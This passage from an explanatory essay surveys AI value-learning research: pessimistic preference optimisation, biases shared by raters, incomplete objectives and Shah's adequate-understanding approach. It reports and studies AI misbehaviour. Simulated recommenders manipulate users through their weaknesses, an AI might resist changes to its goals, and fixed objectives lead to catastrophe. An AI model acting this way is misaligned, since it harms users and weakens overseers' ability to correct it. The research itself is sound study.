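They also penalise policies that move far from the original model. They choose the policy that does best against the strongest rival, under the least favourable F consistent with the data.

The policy's answers depend on which rivals are allowed. Suppose people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2 but have never compared answer 3 with either. The data don't rule out that answer 3 is better than both. If the rival may give answer 3, the policy can guard against that possibility only by giving answer 3 half the time, although nobody has judged it. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by allowing only rivals whose answers the data cover well, so the policy always gives answer 1.

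Under this restriction, they prove that people will prefer the chosen policy to any covered rival with a probability of at least

½ − 2√(Cε)

Here C measures how far the rivals may depart from the data, and ε is how much the remaining versions of F can differ on the answers in the data. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is only 30%, but it rises to 48% if ε falls to 0.0001. The proof assumes that the versions of F considered include the one that produced the comparisons.

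The researchers tested two practical approximations of this method, P3O and PRPO, against three methods without pessimism, using another language model as the judge. On summaries, P3O won between 63% and 66% of comparisons with those three methods. Its summaries were about as long as the ones people preferred, while the three methods without pessimism produced longer ones.

On the helpful-assistant task, one rival beat P3O in 67% of comparisons. Its answers were much longer and more than half of them were lists, which the judge seemed to favor. P3O and PRPO did much better against it when the researchers told the judge to value concise answers too. Longer answers had been rewarded because the judge and the model used in training both preferred them. Pessimism gave no protection against this shared preference, so the researchers had to decide that the extra length was a fault.

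*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a similar approach for AI agents. An adversary builds a model of the world that must fit the agent's past experience but otherwise predicts low rewards, and the agent trains inside that model. The paper acknowledges that the agent can't act at all if the adversary can make every action look disastrous. Its remedies include learning from a mentor and adding examples of actions that turned out well. The agent could also be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is lying. But someone has to choose those questions and supply reliable examples.

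### A bias that all the data share

None of these methods corrects a bias that affects all the data.

| Method | Human errors it can handle | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Forgetting situations that weren't in training; random design mistakes | A designer's consistent misjudgement |
| Inferring preferences from orders | Random mistakes in orders | Orders with a consistent bias |
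| Pessimistic optimisation | Random mistakes in comparisons and gaps in what people compared | A bias that most raters share |

The earlier example of biased raters shows why pessimism isn't enough. After 10,000 comparisons, the learner's estimate of the gap was precise but had the wrong sign, −1 instead of 1, so even a cautious version of that estimate would have scored the better answer far below the worse one.

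The learner could allow for a bias of unknown size towards confident answers, say between 0 and 2. The true gap could then be anywhere from −1 to 1. That range includes the correct value but doesn't show which answer is better. The learner would need labels or another source of information to narrow it. An AI bias detector could help, if it didn't share the raters' bias. Pessimism can protect against a shared bias only if someone has thought to include that bias among the possibilities.

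### Leaving out part of what people value

An AI can also do harm if what it has learned about a person is correct but incomplete. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values a set of attributes and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually improve those attributes only by making the others worse.

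One of their examples is a website that values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. Its recommender system optimizes only the first two. Suppose the total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The recommender instead maximizes its objective by raising revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and leaving the other two at zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1.

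The loss stops there because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any chosen level, under two main conditions. The first is that moving too far from the current state of the world, in any direction, leads to something impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute becomes less valuable or harder to increase as there is more of it. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem applies even if the robot chooses the best path its objective allows, but the theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. In the website example, optimising the incomplete objective helps at first.

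One remedy is to limit the robot's impact. If the robot leaves every attribute its objective omits unchanged, any gain by that objective is a real gain for the person. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid affecting things nobody has told it about. The office assistant might bring fruit to the woman's desk without knowing that she enjoys chatting with colleagues at the trolley.

Another remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most to the person. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, if the robot works slowly enough for the person to keep up and doesn't waste resources. Without the second condition, the robot might sacrifice a great deal of something it has overlooked for a tiny gain, and the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining limited impact with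 regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. But the theory assumes that the person always knows what matters most, and someone who consistently undervalues time with colleagues would leave it out of every update.

### Why knowledge of biases can be dangerous

An AI that separates preferences from biases learns about both, and Gorman and Armstrong argue that knowledge of the biases is the more dangerous. They simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 new videos each day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit irrationality, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is

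exp(−d_R² − d_B²)

where d_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and d_B is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100 × d_R² to the user, compared with doing something else.

Suppose one video has d_R² = 0.05 and d_B² = 0.7, so the user has a 47% chance of finishing it and gains 5 by watching. A second video has d_R² = 0.15 and d_B² = 0.1, so the user has a 78% chance of finishing it but loses 5. A recommender that maximizes completed views will choose the second video, even if it has all of this information.

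In the simulation, a recommender that knew both users' preferences and their weaknesses persuaded them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off by 2.4 on average. One that always chose the video users would like most persuaded them to finish only about 46%, but left them better off by 3 on average. A recommender that initially knew only users' weaknesses began by exploiting those weaknesses as much as it could, while one that initially knew only their preferences did less harm because it had to offer something they liked.

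Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AIs should learn people's preferences before their biases. An AI that learned the biases first, and then worked out preferences from behaviour, could for a time manipulate people without knowing what they wanted. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, extends the recommendation to AIs at every level of power and alignment.

Their simulation supports a weaker conclusion, that learning preferences first only delays the harm. The recommender that began with preferences still pursued completed views, and it became more harmful as it learned users' weaknesses by watching them. The model also assumes that someone can give an AI the preferences directly, but the impossibility result shows that an AI can't learn them from behaviour without some assumption about error. Labelled preferences could provide that assumption without a detailed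 list of weaknesses, but the AI could still work out many of people's biases by comparing those preferences with their behaviour.

### Could an adequate understanding be enough?

Shah began his work on learning biases believing that a superintelligent AI would maximise some utility function, so people would need to give it the right one. He told Filan he no longer agreed with this. He now doubts that an AI will need to infer all human values perfectly. He would prefer to build systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning while they act on it. When a reader asked about this approach, he said the main question was whether it would work in practice.

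An argument in *ambitious vs narrow value learning* supports him. People have some clear goals, such as understanding better what they want and staying in control of their AI systems, that an AI could learn without knowing everything else they value. An AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would leave them able to correct its other mistakes. The office assistant, for example, could learn that the woman wants the final say without first deciding whether cake is a lapse.

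Gorman and Armstrong are less optimistic. They suggest that an AI may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions. Until then, it might resist changes to its goals or manipulate how it learns them. Shah's approach can begin with restricted deployment, but the AI must remain open to correction as it becomes more capable.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes. To prevent this through the objective alone, the agent's designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right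 amount can make it both safe and useful.

This is a strong objection to giving a very capable AI an adequate objective and then leaving it alone. It is weaker against Shah's proposal, in which the objective keeps changing, but the changes have to correct the AI's mistakes before it does serious damage. If people's feedback always has the same bias, more feedback will only make the AI more confident. The bounds on inference error also don't show how much understanding is adequate, because the encouraging ones assume that the learner can tell different preferences apart.

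What counts as adequate also depends on the person. The woman at the trolley might be happy with an assistant that asks before changing her snack, but a smoker trying to quit might not want one that asks every hour whether she wants a cigarette.
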